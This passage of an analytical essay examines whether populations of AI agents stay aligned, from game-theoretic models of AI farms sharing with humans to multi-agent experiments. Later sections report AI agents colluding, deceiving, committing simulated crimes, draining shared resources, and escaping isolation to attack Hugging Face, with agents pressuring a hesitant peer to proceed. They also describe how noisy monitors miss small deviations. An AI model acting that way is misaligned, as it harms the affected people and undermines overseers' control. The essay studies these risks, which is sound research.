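So and Ma also show that agents can settle very close to a uniformly stable equilibrium if they keep some randomness in their replies and adjust slowly enough. Getting twice as close takes about four times as many rounds. The added randomness damps the cycles, so this result is consistent with the finding that "follow the regularized leader" never converges in matching pennies.

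The result holds only "up to strategic equivalence", which limits it considerably. Two games are strategically equivalent if each agent's payoffs in them differ only by amounts that its own choice can't affect. Agents learn identically in both games, but their welfare may differ.

In matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Suppose each agent also loses 4 whenever the other chooses heads. Neither can reduce this loss by changing its own choice, so their incentives stay the same. At equilibrium, each chooses heads half the time and averages −2. If both always chose tails, one would get 1 and the other −1, so both would be better off. The equilibrium is still uniformly stable, but the theorem applies only to the version of the game without the extra losses.

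This kind of harm makes the booking game a dilemma. Whatever the other user's agent does, hoarding raises the payoff of an agent's own user by 1 and lowers the other user's by 2. Without that harm, everyone would do best when both agents hoard. The hoarding equilibrium would pass a welfare test that ignores such harms.

The theorem doesn't apply to hoarding itself, because hoarding is a strict equilibrium, and strict equilibria are stable for a different reason. Each hare catcher keeps catching hares because switching alone would mean a loss, even though both would gain by switching together. At a mixed equilibrium, an agent loses nothing by changing its own mix slightly, so stability depends on how the agents' changes affect one another. Those same effects determine whether the agents could gain by changing together.

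### Whose welfare counts?

These totals cover only the agents in the game, and people outside it may have opposite interests. Ligett and Piliouras describe companies that set prices with learning algorithms. In the standard model, competition drives prices down to cost, so companies make no profit at equilibrium. But learning algorithms may not reach that equilibrium, and the companies can make substantial profits.

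Ligett and Piliouras present this as another case in which learning does better than the equilibrium, and it does for the companies. Suppose a product costs 5 to make and 100 buyers would each pay up to 10 for it. At a price of 5, the buyers gain 500 in total and the companies gain nothing. At a price of 7, the companies gain 200 and the buyers gain 300. The total gain is still 500, but the welfare of the agents, here the companies, has risen at the buyers' expense.

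The media model includes users as well as developers, but it covers safety only for the person who uses the product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that it leaves out wider effects, such as biased decisions that harm minority groups. A product used to screen job applicants could be safe for the employer but unfair to the applicants. The employer would have no reason to stop using it, so the cycle that punishes unsafe developers in the model wouldn't start.

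Anyone who wants to protect people outside the game therefore has to define the safe set by what happens to those people. Showing that the system stays in that set takes a separate argument, because the agents' payoffs may not depend at all on whether it does. In Chassang's economy, for example, a minimum supply of beer for humans would be a reasonable floor, but every unit a farm sends them slows the farm's expansion. A floor on people's influence over decisions could be even harder to maintain, since people who have lost that influence may be unable to restore it.

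## Can aligned agents keep a changing population aligned?

In Chassang's economy, selection favours farms that send humans nothing, because they have more beer left for expansion. Chassang leaves humans out of every decision and asks whether the farms could still keep each other sharing with humans. Their only way to do this is to refuse to trade with farms that don't share. No farm can make beer alone, so a farm without trading partners produces nothing and stops spreading.

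This works only if each farm sees its partner's principles before it decides whether to trade, which Chassang assumes. His first test of stability is close to the test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). A very large population passes if it returns to its earlier state under replicator dynamics after a few mutants of any one type join it.

### Why chains of rules unravel

Farms that send half their beer to humans and trade with anyone fail this test, because selfish farms outgrow them. One remedy is to add a rule against trading with farms that don't share, which leaves a lone selfish farm with no partners. Chassang calls farms that follow both rules altruistic enforcers.

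The enforcers are vulnerable to newcomers that share but trade with anyone. While everyone shares, these newcomers do exactly as well as the enforcers, so their numbers can drift upwards, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat agents. If the newcomers make up a fraction u of the population, a rare selfish farm can trade with them and invests u on average, while the other farms invest 0.5. Selfish farms therefore spread once u passes 1/2.

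The enforcers could also refuse to trade with farms that trade with non-sharers. But then a newcomer could drop that extra rule without losing any partners, and the same drift would start there. Chassang proves that this flaw exists in every finite chain of such rules and in every mixture of farms that follow them. No farm checks whether its partner follows the last rule in the chain, so a mutant that drops it never does worse than the farms it came from. Once no farm follows the last rule, farms can drop the one before it without losing partners either.

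A wholly selfish population passes the test. A mutant that shares half its beer invests at most half as much as its neighbours, and one that refuses selfish partners has almost nobody to trade with.

### A rule that protects itself

An endless chain would solve the problem, but a single rule can replace it. Under this rule, a farm trades only with farms that have all of its commitments, including the rule itself. A farm that drops any commitment then loses its trade with every farm that follows the rule. Chassang calls farms with this rule altruistic norm enforcers.

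Let s be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to humans, and ε the share of mutants in the population. A norm enforcer meets another with probability 1 − ε and then invests 1 − s, so it invests (1 − s)(1 − ε) on average. A mutant can trade only with other mutants, so it invests at most ε. The mutants therefore die out if

ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

The larger the share of their beer that norm enforcers send to humans, the smaller the group of mutants they can repel. When they send half, they can repel any group that makes up less than a third of the population. That limit would be about 47% if they sent only 10% of their beer, and about 9% if they sent 90%.

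### When mutations never stop

When s is 1/2, norm enforcers need more than two-thirds of the plots to gain ground on selfish farms, while selfish farms need only a third to take over. If mutations never stop, this difference decides which type is stochastically stable.

Chassang works this out for N farms, of which one dies and is replaced at a time. When k of them are selfish, a fall in that number is (1 − s)(N − k)/k times as likely as a rise. Combining these ratios for every k gives the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over the whole population:

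- A selfish farm takes over from norm enforcers with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N−1).
- A norm enforcer takes over from selfish farms with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1).

With ten farms and s = 1/2, these chances are about 2.6% and 0.005%. If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the share of the long run in which every farm is a norm enforcer is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)),

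or about 0.2%. Sharing is the whole cause of this, since the formula gives 50% when s is 0. Being less generous helps only in small populations. If norm enforcers sent just 10% to humans, their share of the long run would be about 28% with ten farms but only 0.003% with 100.

As in the stag hunt, however, the long-run outcome may take a very long time to appear. With 100 farms and s = 1/2, a lone selfish mutant takes over from norm enforcers about four times in 10¹⁸. If mutants appeared one at a time, sharing would in practice last forever. Sharing can collapse within a period that people care about only if mutations are common enough for many selfish farms to exist at once.

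### Sharing only from strength

Chassang proposes a type of farm he calls the pragmatic norm enforcer, which refuses outsiders and shares its beer only when there are enough farms like it. In one of his calculations, these farms start to refuse outsiders when they make up 50% of the population. They start to share at 85% and steadily share more until they send half their beer to humans at 95%. The table shows how much each type of farm invests on average when the rest of the population is selfish.

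| Pragmatic farms | They send humans | A pragmatic farm invests | A selfish farm invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | Nothing | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 96% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.04 |

Chassang proves that a pragmatic farm never invests less than a selfish one if the pragmatic farms wait until they are at least half the population before refusing outsiders, and don't share until they have started refusing and make up at least 1/(2 − s) of the population. Here s is now the largest fraction of their beer they ever share, so if they share up to half, the threshold for sharing is two-thirds of the population. Under these conditions, a lone pragmatic mutant is at least as likely to take over a selfish population as a lone selfish mutant is to take over a pragmatic one, so in the long run all the farms are pragmatic at least half the time.

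With ten farms and the thresholds in the table, a lone pragmatic farm takes over about 14% of the time and a lone selfish farm about 0.15% of the time. In the long run, the population is therefore pragmatic about 99% of the time.

### Do people enforce norms this way?

People also punish cheats even when this leaves them worse off. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) explains how this could have evolved. Existing models suggested that altruistic cooperation between unrelated people would be evolutionarily stable only in small groups. The paper's explanation relies partly on competition between groups, since groups with enough punishers cooperate more and tend to displace others. Within a group, punishers are at little disadvantage once cheats are rare, because they rarely have to punish anyone.

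Norm enforcement is harder to sustain among Chassang's farms than in human groups. Punishment in a human group helps that group, but the beer that farms send to humans leaves the farms' economy. If a region of norm enforcers competed for land with a region of selfish farms, the enforcers would have half as much beer to invest, so competition between groups would work against sharing.

The pragmatic rule resembles behaviour described in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), which observes that people often gang up on free-riders and punish them when doing so is worthwhile. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) watched such coordination develop among students playing in groups of ten. Punishment worked better when more students joined in. In one experiment, each group left written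 advice for the next, much as a farm passes on its principles.

Researchers dispute whether people punish to uphold group norms. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) compared the theory that they do with the theory that punishment increases the punisher's own gains from cooperation. Wherever the predictions differed, subjects behaved as the theory of personal gain predicted. If that is generally true, human societies are weak evidence that agents would keep enforcing a norm that benefits someone else.

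### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated the economy with a language model making the decisions. He used GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model for routine work. Franzen (2026) reported its release on 22 September in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. Each farm's only memory was its constitution, a list of up to ten principles in plain English.

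In each round, the model chose one of two seeds for each farm to plant. It then saw the constitution of the farm's trading partner and accepted or refused the trade. It also decided how much of any beer to send to humans. New farms replaced 40 of the old ones. For each farm, there was also a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of the farm's principles from scratch, knowing only what had happened to the farm in that round. Finally, the model added to every constitution whatever the farm had learned, such as which seeds grew best.

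All the farms in a run started with the same constitution. Each constitution required farms to send at least 50% of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. Altruistic enforcers also had to refuse partners that didn't commit to sending at least 40%, and norm enforcers had to refuse partners without similar trading rules. The table gives averages over ten runs for each constitution. Chassang calls the percentage of beer sent to humans the alignment share.

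| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Trades accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer than altruistic enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they refused so many trades that there was less to divide. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans about a quarter more beer than either of the other types. With only ten runs each, that difference is borderline significant (p-values of about 0.05).

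Sharing declined under every constitution. Over the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic farms shared more throughout.

Few constitutions became openly selfish. Instead, promises to humans grew weaker, became conditional or were replaced by notes about seeds. Near the end of the runs, farms shared little but still refused many trades. Enforcement can evidently outlast the sharing it was meant to protect, leaving people without the beer or the benefit of a productive economy.

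Chassang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the four constitutions ranked in the same order, with alignment shares of 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%. He also tried GPT-5 mini with two methods of revising constitutions, but ran each combination only once. Pragmatic farms again did best, at 42% and 40%. Norm enforcers did worse than altruistic enforcers in one of the two comparisons, so the evidence that their self-protecting rule improves on a simple one is weaker than the evidence for the pragmatic version.

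### Was the stable constitution really tested?

The pragmatic farms' constitution didn't meet the theorem's conditions, so their decline doesn't contradict the theorem. In the theory, pragmatic farms send humans nothing while they are in the minority, but in the simulation their constitution instructed them to send 30% even when their partner had made no commitment to share. That left them only 70% of their beer to invest, while a selfish farm invested all of it. Chassang chose 30% because sharing in the earlier runs had declined gradually instead of stopping at once.

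All three enforcing constitutions also had a loophole, because they required farms to send humans at least 50% but to accept partners that promised only 40%. A farm that cut its own share to 40% would keep its partners and invest 60% instead of 50%, so selection favoured the cut. A tolerance meant for honest differences can become the new standard in this way, though that can't explain a fall to 6%.

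### Forgetting is easier than rediscovering

Chassang's long-run formulas assume that a selfish farm is as likely to turn into an enforcer as an enforcer is to turn selfish. He doubts this because there are many ways to weaken a sentence about sharing with humans, but a model that was never given the sentence is unlikely to produce it. He adds that some sharing might return on its own, since language models are trained on a lot of text about charity and business ethics.

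An example shows how much the assumption matters. A very large population of farms follows replicator dynamics. Farms can lose their principles but never regain them, and every farm that loses them becomes selfish. The pragmatic farms use the thresholds given earlier, and norm enforcers always send half their beer to humans. Each cell gives the share of farms that keep their principles and the beer that humans receive per farm in the population.

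| Rate of loss per average farm lifetime | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% keep them, humans get 0.38 | 89% keep them, humans get 0.17 |
| 18% | None keep them, humans get 0 | 79% keep them, humans get 0 |

At the lower rate, the unconditional rule gives humans more than twice as much. At the higher rate, norm enforcers die out. Pragmatic farms survive as a large majority but never reach the 85% at which they would begin to share, so humans receive nothing even though most of the population still has constitutions committed to human welfare.

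If pragmatic farms fall below half the population, they behave just like selfish farms, so selection no longer favours either type. Forgetting alone then reduces the number of pragmatic farms to zero.

### What if agents can't see each other's principles?

The farms can discipline each other only because they can read each other's constitutions. Developers could make this possible for AI agents too, and Anthropic already publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models. But as Chassang notes, publishing a constitution doesn't prove that an agent applies it to each decision. He suggests that agents could judge one another by their past choices instead.

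*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives a reason to worry about that alternative. In its model, firms own machines, and each machine's software divides its output between consumer goods and copies of the machine. In an efficient economy, every machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and the rest of its output goes to people. Humans control the electricity and can cut off a machine's power, but they can't change its software.

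If buyers can read the software perfectly, the efficient economy can be stable. The market price of machines that make too many copies of themselves falls to zero, so their owners have no reason to give them enough power to spread. If buyers can't read the software at all, such machines get as much power as any others and multiply. Ely and Szentes also consider buyers who see an imprecise measure of how many copies a machine has made. They prove that, however small the error, in the only stable equilibrium machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

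Suppose that readings are never wrong by more than 0.1 and that errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. Efficient machines then produce readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a reading above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves an average of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies, so it spreads. Halving the excess to 0.005 would halve the machine's advantage but cut its risk of detection to a quarter, so a machine with a small enough excess always spreads.

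The proof depends on large errors becoming vanishingly rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would exceed the normal range 5% of the time. If buyers scrapped its copies each time, it would leave about 0.96 copies on average and die out. A monitor with a hard limit on its errors might therefore keep small deviations from spreading, though few real measurements have such a limit.

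The farms in Chassang's theory either share a fixed amount or share nothing, so they cannot deviate by a small amount. Real agents could slightly reduce what they give people and stay within the range of honest variation. If their partners judged them by noisy records, each small cut might go unpunished and become the starting point for the next.

### Would humans really be absent?

*The Selfish Machine* rejects the premise that selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones, arguing that people with foresight choose which systems to keep and may select for obedience and docility, as they have with domesticated animals. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), this argument was largely a response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had claimed that natural selection favours AI over humans. *The Selfish Machine* grants that AI systems reproducing without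 human supervision could be a grave danger.

Chassang studies exactly that case, so this objection applies more to using his results for AI companies today than to the results themselves. The objection must also account for Ely and Szentes's model, in which humans control both the market and the power supply but still lose because they can't detect small deviations. Unlike AI developers, however, those humans can't retrain a machine. Human control probably helps most when people can both notice a fault and correct it.

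Aligned agents could help keep a population aligned by reporting what they see. Chassang compares rogue agents to insurgents, who depend on the people around them keeping quiet, and suggests training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, preserve the evidence and explain it to humans. He warns that weak safeguards can teach agents to get around them, much as low doses of antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. He therefore proposes holding some of the most capable models back from wide use, so that the agents these models may have to control can't adapt to them in advance.

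### One producer or one model

Refusing to trade works only if agents need partners. A company that grew both barley and hops could ignore every refusal, and Chassang accepts that his approach can't work where production is highly concentrated. He argues that having few AI providers wouldn't necessarily cause this problem, because many independent agents could use the same model and still follow different principles.

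But agents that share a model may all make the same mistake at once, and norm enforcers that send half their beer to humans can't recover if more than a third of them turn selfish together. The model also decides how each constitution gets rewritten, so a tendency to drop promises to humans would affect every family of farms at once. The pragmatic constitution kept its advantage when Chassang repeated his runs with models other than GPT-6 Luna. But one model made all the decisions in each run, so the results don't show what happens when agents that run on different models have to judge each other.

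Agents today also don't generally get to copy themselves by doing well. Chassang thinks the spread of ideas from agent to agent, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, is a closer match to current systems.

### Does conditional sharing still count as alignment?

A pragmatic farm in the minority sends humans nothing and trades freely with selfish farms, so its behavior looks the same as theirs. It could still be aligned with human welfare. In a selfish population, an unconditional sharer soon disappears, and its principles disappear with it. An agent that cared about how much beer people get in the long run might therefore hold back until sharing could last. Chassang argues similarly that, for companies and governments, a principle that puts its holders at a disadvantage may survive better if they relax it in hostile conditions.

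This defence works only if sharing resumes soon enough to matter. In the example with ten farms, suppose that one mutant appears each year and that a successful one takes over quickly. A selfish period then lasts about seven years on average, and a pragmatic one more than 600. Selfish periods are much shorter, but people who depend on the beer may not survive one. If farms forget their principles more easily than they rediscover them, selfish periods will last longer.

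It also makes agents harder to check. A selfish agent could claim to be waiting for better conditions, and only a change in those conditions would expose it. The simulation's constitution reduced this problem by requiring pragmatic farms to always send humans at least 30%. This minimum gives people something to live on and inspectors something to verify, but it also means the farms lose ground to selfish ones whenever they are in the minority.

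## What happened when individually well-behaved models were put together?

Chassang wrote his farms' principles himself and watched how they changed. Other researchers have taken models that often behave well alone and tested them in groups.

### Teams built from one model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model, using 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models. Ten tasks called for a consultant's proposal, such as a plan for a regional bank to raise its profits. Each of these drew on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. The bank task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which faced a large settlement over discriminatory lending. The other two tasks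 called for a program to recommend news articles and a program to decide which intensive-care patients should get treatment for sepsis.

In every task, unethical choices could help the business. For example, false news stories attracted more views than true ones, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A language model gave each proposal two scores, one for business value and one for how well it followed the principles in Claude's constitution. For the software, the researchers measured results directly, such as the percentage of recommended articles that were false. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the teams' scores were above or below those of single agents.

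| | Business (Opus 4.1) | Ethics (Opus 4.1) | Ethics (Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In all three settings, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better for the business and worse on ethics than single agents. Single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also gave the teams lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

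Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. One is the division of work. A manager agent split each task into parts, and an agent that only had to forecast revenue or search the web rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. Anything the manager left out of an agent's instructions, including ethical limits, tended to disappear. Single agents saw the whole problem. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model's predictions.

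The other cause is that objections did not spread. In the consulting teams, other agents ignored those that raised ethical concerns and then left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Chassang's norm enforcers protect their principles by refusing to deal with farms that lack them, but in these teams exclusion worked against the agents that objected, because their colleagues could finish the job without them.

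In this experiment, the disturbance is the move from working alone to working in a team, and the property that should persist is the model's adherence to its developer's rules over a single project. The researchers didn't test whether a team would recover after being pushed off course. They did try 90 arrangements of the consulting team, with 3 to 16 agents, and found that the arrangement made little difference to the gap. Simple forms of review didn't close the gap either.

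Better training might narrow the gap between single agents and teams. With the later Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in two of the three settings. In the third, the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't shrink. The results also differ between developers. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similarly large gap, but GPT-4.1 didn't, because its single agents already scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini teams had trouble sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that realistic cases of the problem exist, not that every model has it.

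### Five simulated towns

Some problems may take longer than a single project to appear. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents could visit more than 40 places, send messages, transfer credits and vote on new rules, and they had to keep earning energy to survive. Every town had the same roles, starting conditions and bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Only the models differed. The mixed town had three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents.

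The crime counts below come from the company's own announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*. They cover successful punches, thefts and arson.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (the town ended after about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

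Akkil and colleagues give a lower count of 237 for the mixed town. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, so the Grok town's total was lower only because it ended early.

Keeping the rules and surviving are different properties. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died because they didn't do what was needed to stay alive. The Gemini agents broke the rules constantly and all survived. A regulator who counted only crimes would rate the GPT-5-mini town almost as safe as the Claude town, even after all the GPT-5-mini agents had died.

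The Claude town's record also depends on which rules are counted. Akkil and colleagues found 18 cases there of an agent telling others it had run out of credits and asking for one, when the ledger showed it still had some. No other town had as many, though the Grok town had four in only four days. The rules banned deception, so the Claude agents weren't fully law-abiding even among themselves.

Resistance to other types of agent is a separate property, and only the mixed town provides evidence about it. The two Claude agents there committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, but one of them committed all three, so this is evidence about a single agent. If all ten agents in the Claude town were as active as these two, the same rate would have produced about 15 crimes there instead of none. That difference is too large to attribute to chance if the crimes were independent, but crimes by the same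 agent may not be.

Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Safe peers could also make an unsafe agent safer, since crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this difference to the influence of the less violent majority, but retaliation could also explain it. If Grok agents tend to hit back, ten of them together will fight far more than three among peaceful neighbours, even if their norms don't change. The pricing agents that were stable alone but unstable together had the same kind of feedback.

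Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, which might look like a recovery. By then, however, seven of the ten agents were dead.

The mixed town also doesn't test whether newcomers can invade, because it was mixed from the start and successful agents didn't multiply. A direct test would add one Gemini agent to a town of Claude agents and let the models that did best replace the others.

### Did the towns reach attractors?

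Akkil and colleagues write that the five towns "converge to distinct attractor states". A system that starts near an attractor moves toward it, so showing that one exists requires starting the system from different states, or disturbing it and seeing whether it returns. The towns all started under the same conditions, and the comparison included no shocks, although the platform can simulate them.

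They ran each town several times and report the same general pattern each time, but the figures come from one run per town. Repeated runs from the same starting conditions can show that an outcome is reproducible, but not that it is an attractor, which the system would also reach from other nearby starting conditions. Even reproducibility takes more than a few runs to establish, because an outcome with a 37% chance of occurring would still appear in three runs out of three about 5% of the time.

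Extinction is an absorbing state, whether or not it is also an attractor. Only the agents could vote to create new agents, so a town with no agents left could never recover.

Emergence AI also has a stake in the results. It develops its own software for running groups of agents, and it ends its announcement by calling for "formally verified safety architectures" and inviting collaborators. It has published the prompts and logs, so others should be able to check the counts.

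### Reasonable withdrawals from a shared reserve

A group can also do harm when no agent breaks a rule. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four agents in charge of four electricity users who shared a reserve. Each user generated a surplus by day but ended up 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each night, a total of 11 kWh. The agents could make up the shortfall from the reserve, cut some of the users' consumption, or fall back on outside power.

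The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30. Each day it gained

r × S × (1 − S/60),

where S is the energy left in it and r is its rate of renewal. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. In the scarcest of the four main conditions, r was 0.611, so the reserve could gain at most 9.17 kWh a day. If the agents drew 11 kWh every night, it would drop to about 28.2 after the first night. The decline would then speed up, because the gain shrinks as the reserve does. At 15 kWh, the reserve would gain only about 6.9 a day.

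Ignoring wear and losses, the reserve would have stayed at 30 if each agent had drawn about 0.46 kWh less each night, which is under 5% of its user's nightly demand.

Each of the experiment's 180 runs lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. The reserve held up well when its maximum daily gain at least matched the agents' shortfall. In the scarcest condition, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort, usually between the 14th and 20th rounds. More than 93% of the outside power they needed in that condition came in the second half of the run, so they were mainly hurting their own later supply.

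Each withdrawal met a real need, and each agent had instructions to maintain its own supply throughout the run. The agents knew heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested users would do at an approximate equilibrium. Such users would preserve the reserve if each round mattered 95% as much to them as the one before, but at 90% they would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, although the experiment can't show whether they were impatient, planned badly or failed to coordinate. More reasoning greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini, but not for the other two models.

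The test here is whether a group stays in a safe set when nobody disturbs it. The groups left the safe set without being disturbed, and none that emptied the reserve restored it before the run ended. The agents were at best faithful to their own users, so the result doesn't show how agents that all pursue human welfare would behave.

### Alignment instructions in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) tested a possible remedy, instructing agents to protect each other. ("Iatrogenesis" is harm caused by treatment.) Groups of ten agents played residents of a facility under an authority figure, and over 15 turns they faced growing pressure to accept coercion and exclude those who resisted. Some agents had a short instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people.

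The first study had 150 runs in English and Japanese. Fukui counted keywords and similar markers to score each group on an index that rises when agents write private monologues or sexual content and falls when they use protective language. In English, the average score fell from 1.27 when no agent had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. In a second study, with 1,174 runs in 16 languages, the instruction improved scores as intended in eight languages and had no effect or worsened them in the other eight. The improvement in English held across three families of models, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

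He explains this by pointing out that about 89% of the protective statements in Japanese were general appeals to harmony, compared with 41% in English. Such appeals, like saying that everyone should support each other, don't confront the person doing the harm.

The Japanese groups may not have behaved worse, because a private monologue raises the index even if the agent is thinking about how to object. The instruction also helped on another measure. Late in the scenario, when the authority figure tried to silence the residents, refusals were more common in Japanese groups where every agent had the instruction (74%) than in those where none did (52%).

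Fukui's published scores also can't have come from the method he describes. Rescaling the measurements separately for each combination of language and share of instructed agents would give every combination an average of zero, not the averages above. He describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract, but states in the methods section that the first one, where the reversal appeared, was not. His results are a good reason to test groups in more than one language, but only weak evidence that alignment instructions cause harm.

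### Goals that spread through messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they set up a shared message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

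Goals spread quickly through the board. Of 533 agents active on it during the attack, over 90% soon joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. Many that joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to benefit the group, and others pressed them to do so.

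OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four kinds of misalignment that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent stopped because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, and another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A few agents had a lot of influence. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine of which had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. The committed agents in the convention-tipping experiments only repeated their own choice, whereas agents on this board could also argue, assign work and recruit others to pass it on.

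The agents' communication was resilient in the sense that it returned after a disturbance. OpenAI cleared an earlier message board in early July while repairing the affected system, without understanding the board's importance. The agents still had reasons to send messages, and they had a new board on 8 July, the day the repaired system came back.

It is harder to judge how likely a typical agent would be to join such an attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of those that found the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure comes from this selected group. Many agents were also copies of one model, so some might have had similar ideas independently. Messages must still have mattered a great deal, because hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack within hours of a discovery that one agent had shared.

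The incident can't show what happens when aligned agents meet. OpenAI reports that the agents ran with reduced safeguards and that earlier training had reinforced attempts to get around the limits of their tasks. Most of the evidence also comes through the company. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days without pay from it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes.

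### Were the agents aligned to begin with?

None of these studies established that the agents were fully aligned before they met. Opus 4.1 sometimes broke its developer's principles when working alone, though less often than in a team. The Claude agents in the simulated town lied about their credits even when there were no other models to learn from. The energy agents had instructions to look after themselves, and Fukui's agents had only a paragraph of text telling them to behave well. Someone who believes that aligned agents produce stable outcomes can therefore accept every result and reply that these agents weren't aligned. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives that reply some support.

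But if every failure in a group counts as proof that its members were misaligned, no experiment could count against this reply. Developers also have to decide whether to release a model based on the tests they can run, and most of those tests involve one agent at a time. Whatever the fault is called, the possibility that a model passes alone but fails in a group matters a great deal for that decision.

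A fairer test would define "aligned", for each agent and for the group, before the agents interact. It would also need far more evidence about single agents than these studies collected. An agent that breaks a rule on average once in every 10,000 actions has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 single-action trials alone without a fault. Ten such agents that take 4,000 actions each will break about four rules in total, even if they have no influence on each other. To blame the interaction, researchers would have to show that the group broke more rules than this. They could compare it with the same agents taking the same number of actions with the messages switched off.

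Researchers would also have to test the agents alone in the situations that groups create. One way is to record everything an agent in the group saw before each decision and give the same material to fresh copies working alone. If the copies also make bad decisions, the original tests missed a fault in the individual agents. If every decision is acceptable by a standard fixed in advance but the group's result is not, the problem comes from how the agents interact.

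This test would separate the two causes that Shen and colleagues found. An agent that accurately forecasts revenue for a harmful plan it has never seen would probably pass, but one that stops emailing a colleague for raising an ethical concern probably wouldn't.

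## Which kinds of stability matter for catastrophic risk?

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. Extinction was an absorbing state for the simulated towns. Human extinction is another, and so is a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future.

Stochastic stability is useless as a guide when a system has absorbing states, because it concerns only where the system spends its time in the long run. If a catastrophe can happen from any state, with a yearly probability that never falls below some fixed level, the system always ends in the catastrophe, whatever its agents want. A careful society and a reckless one then differ only in how long they are likely to last, so it is more useful to measure the chance of avoiding the catastrophe over a stated period. If the yearly risk is always r, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T.

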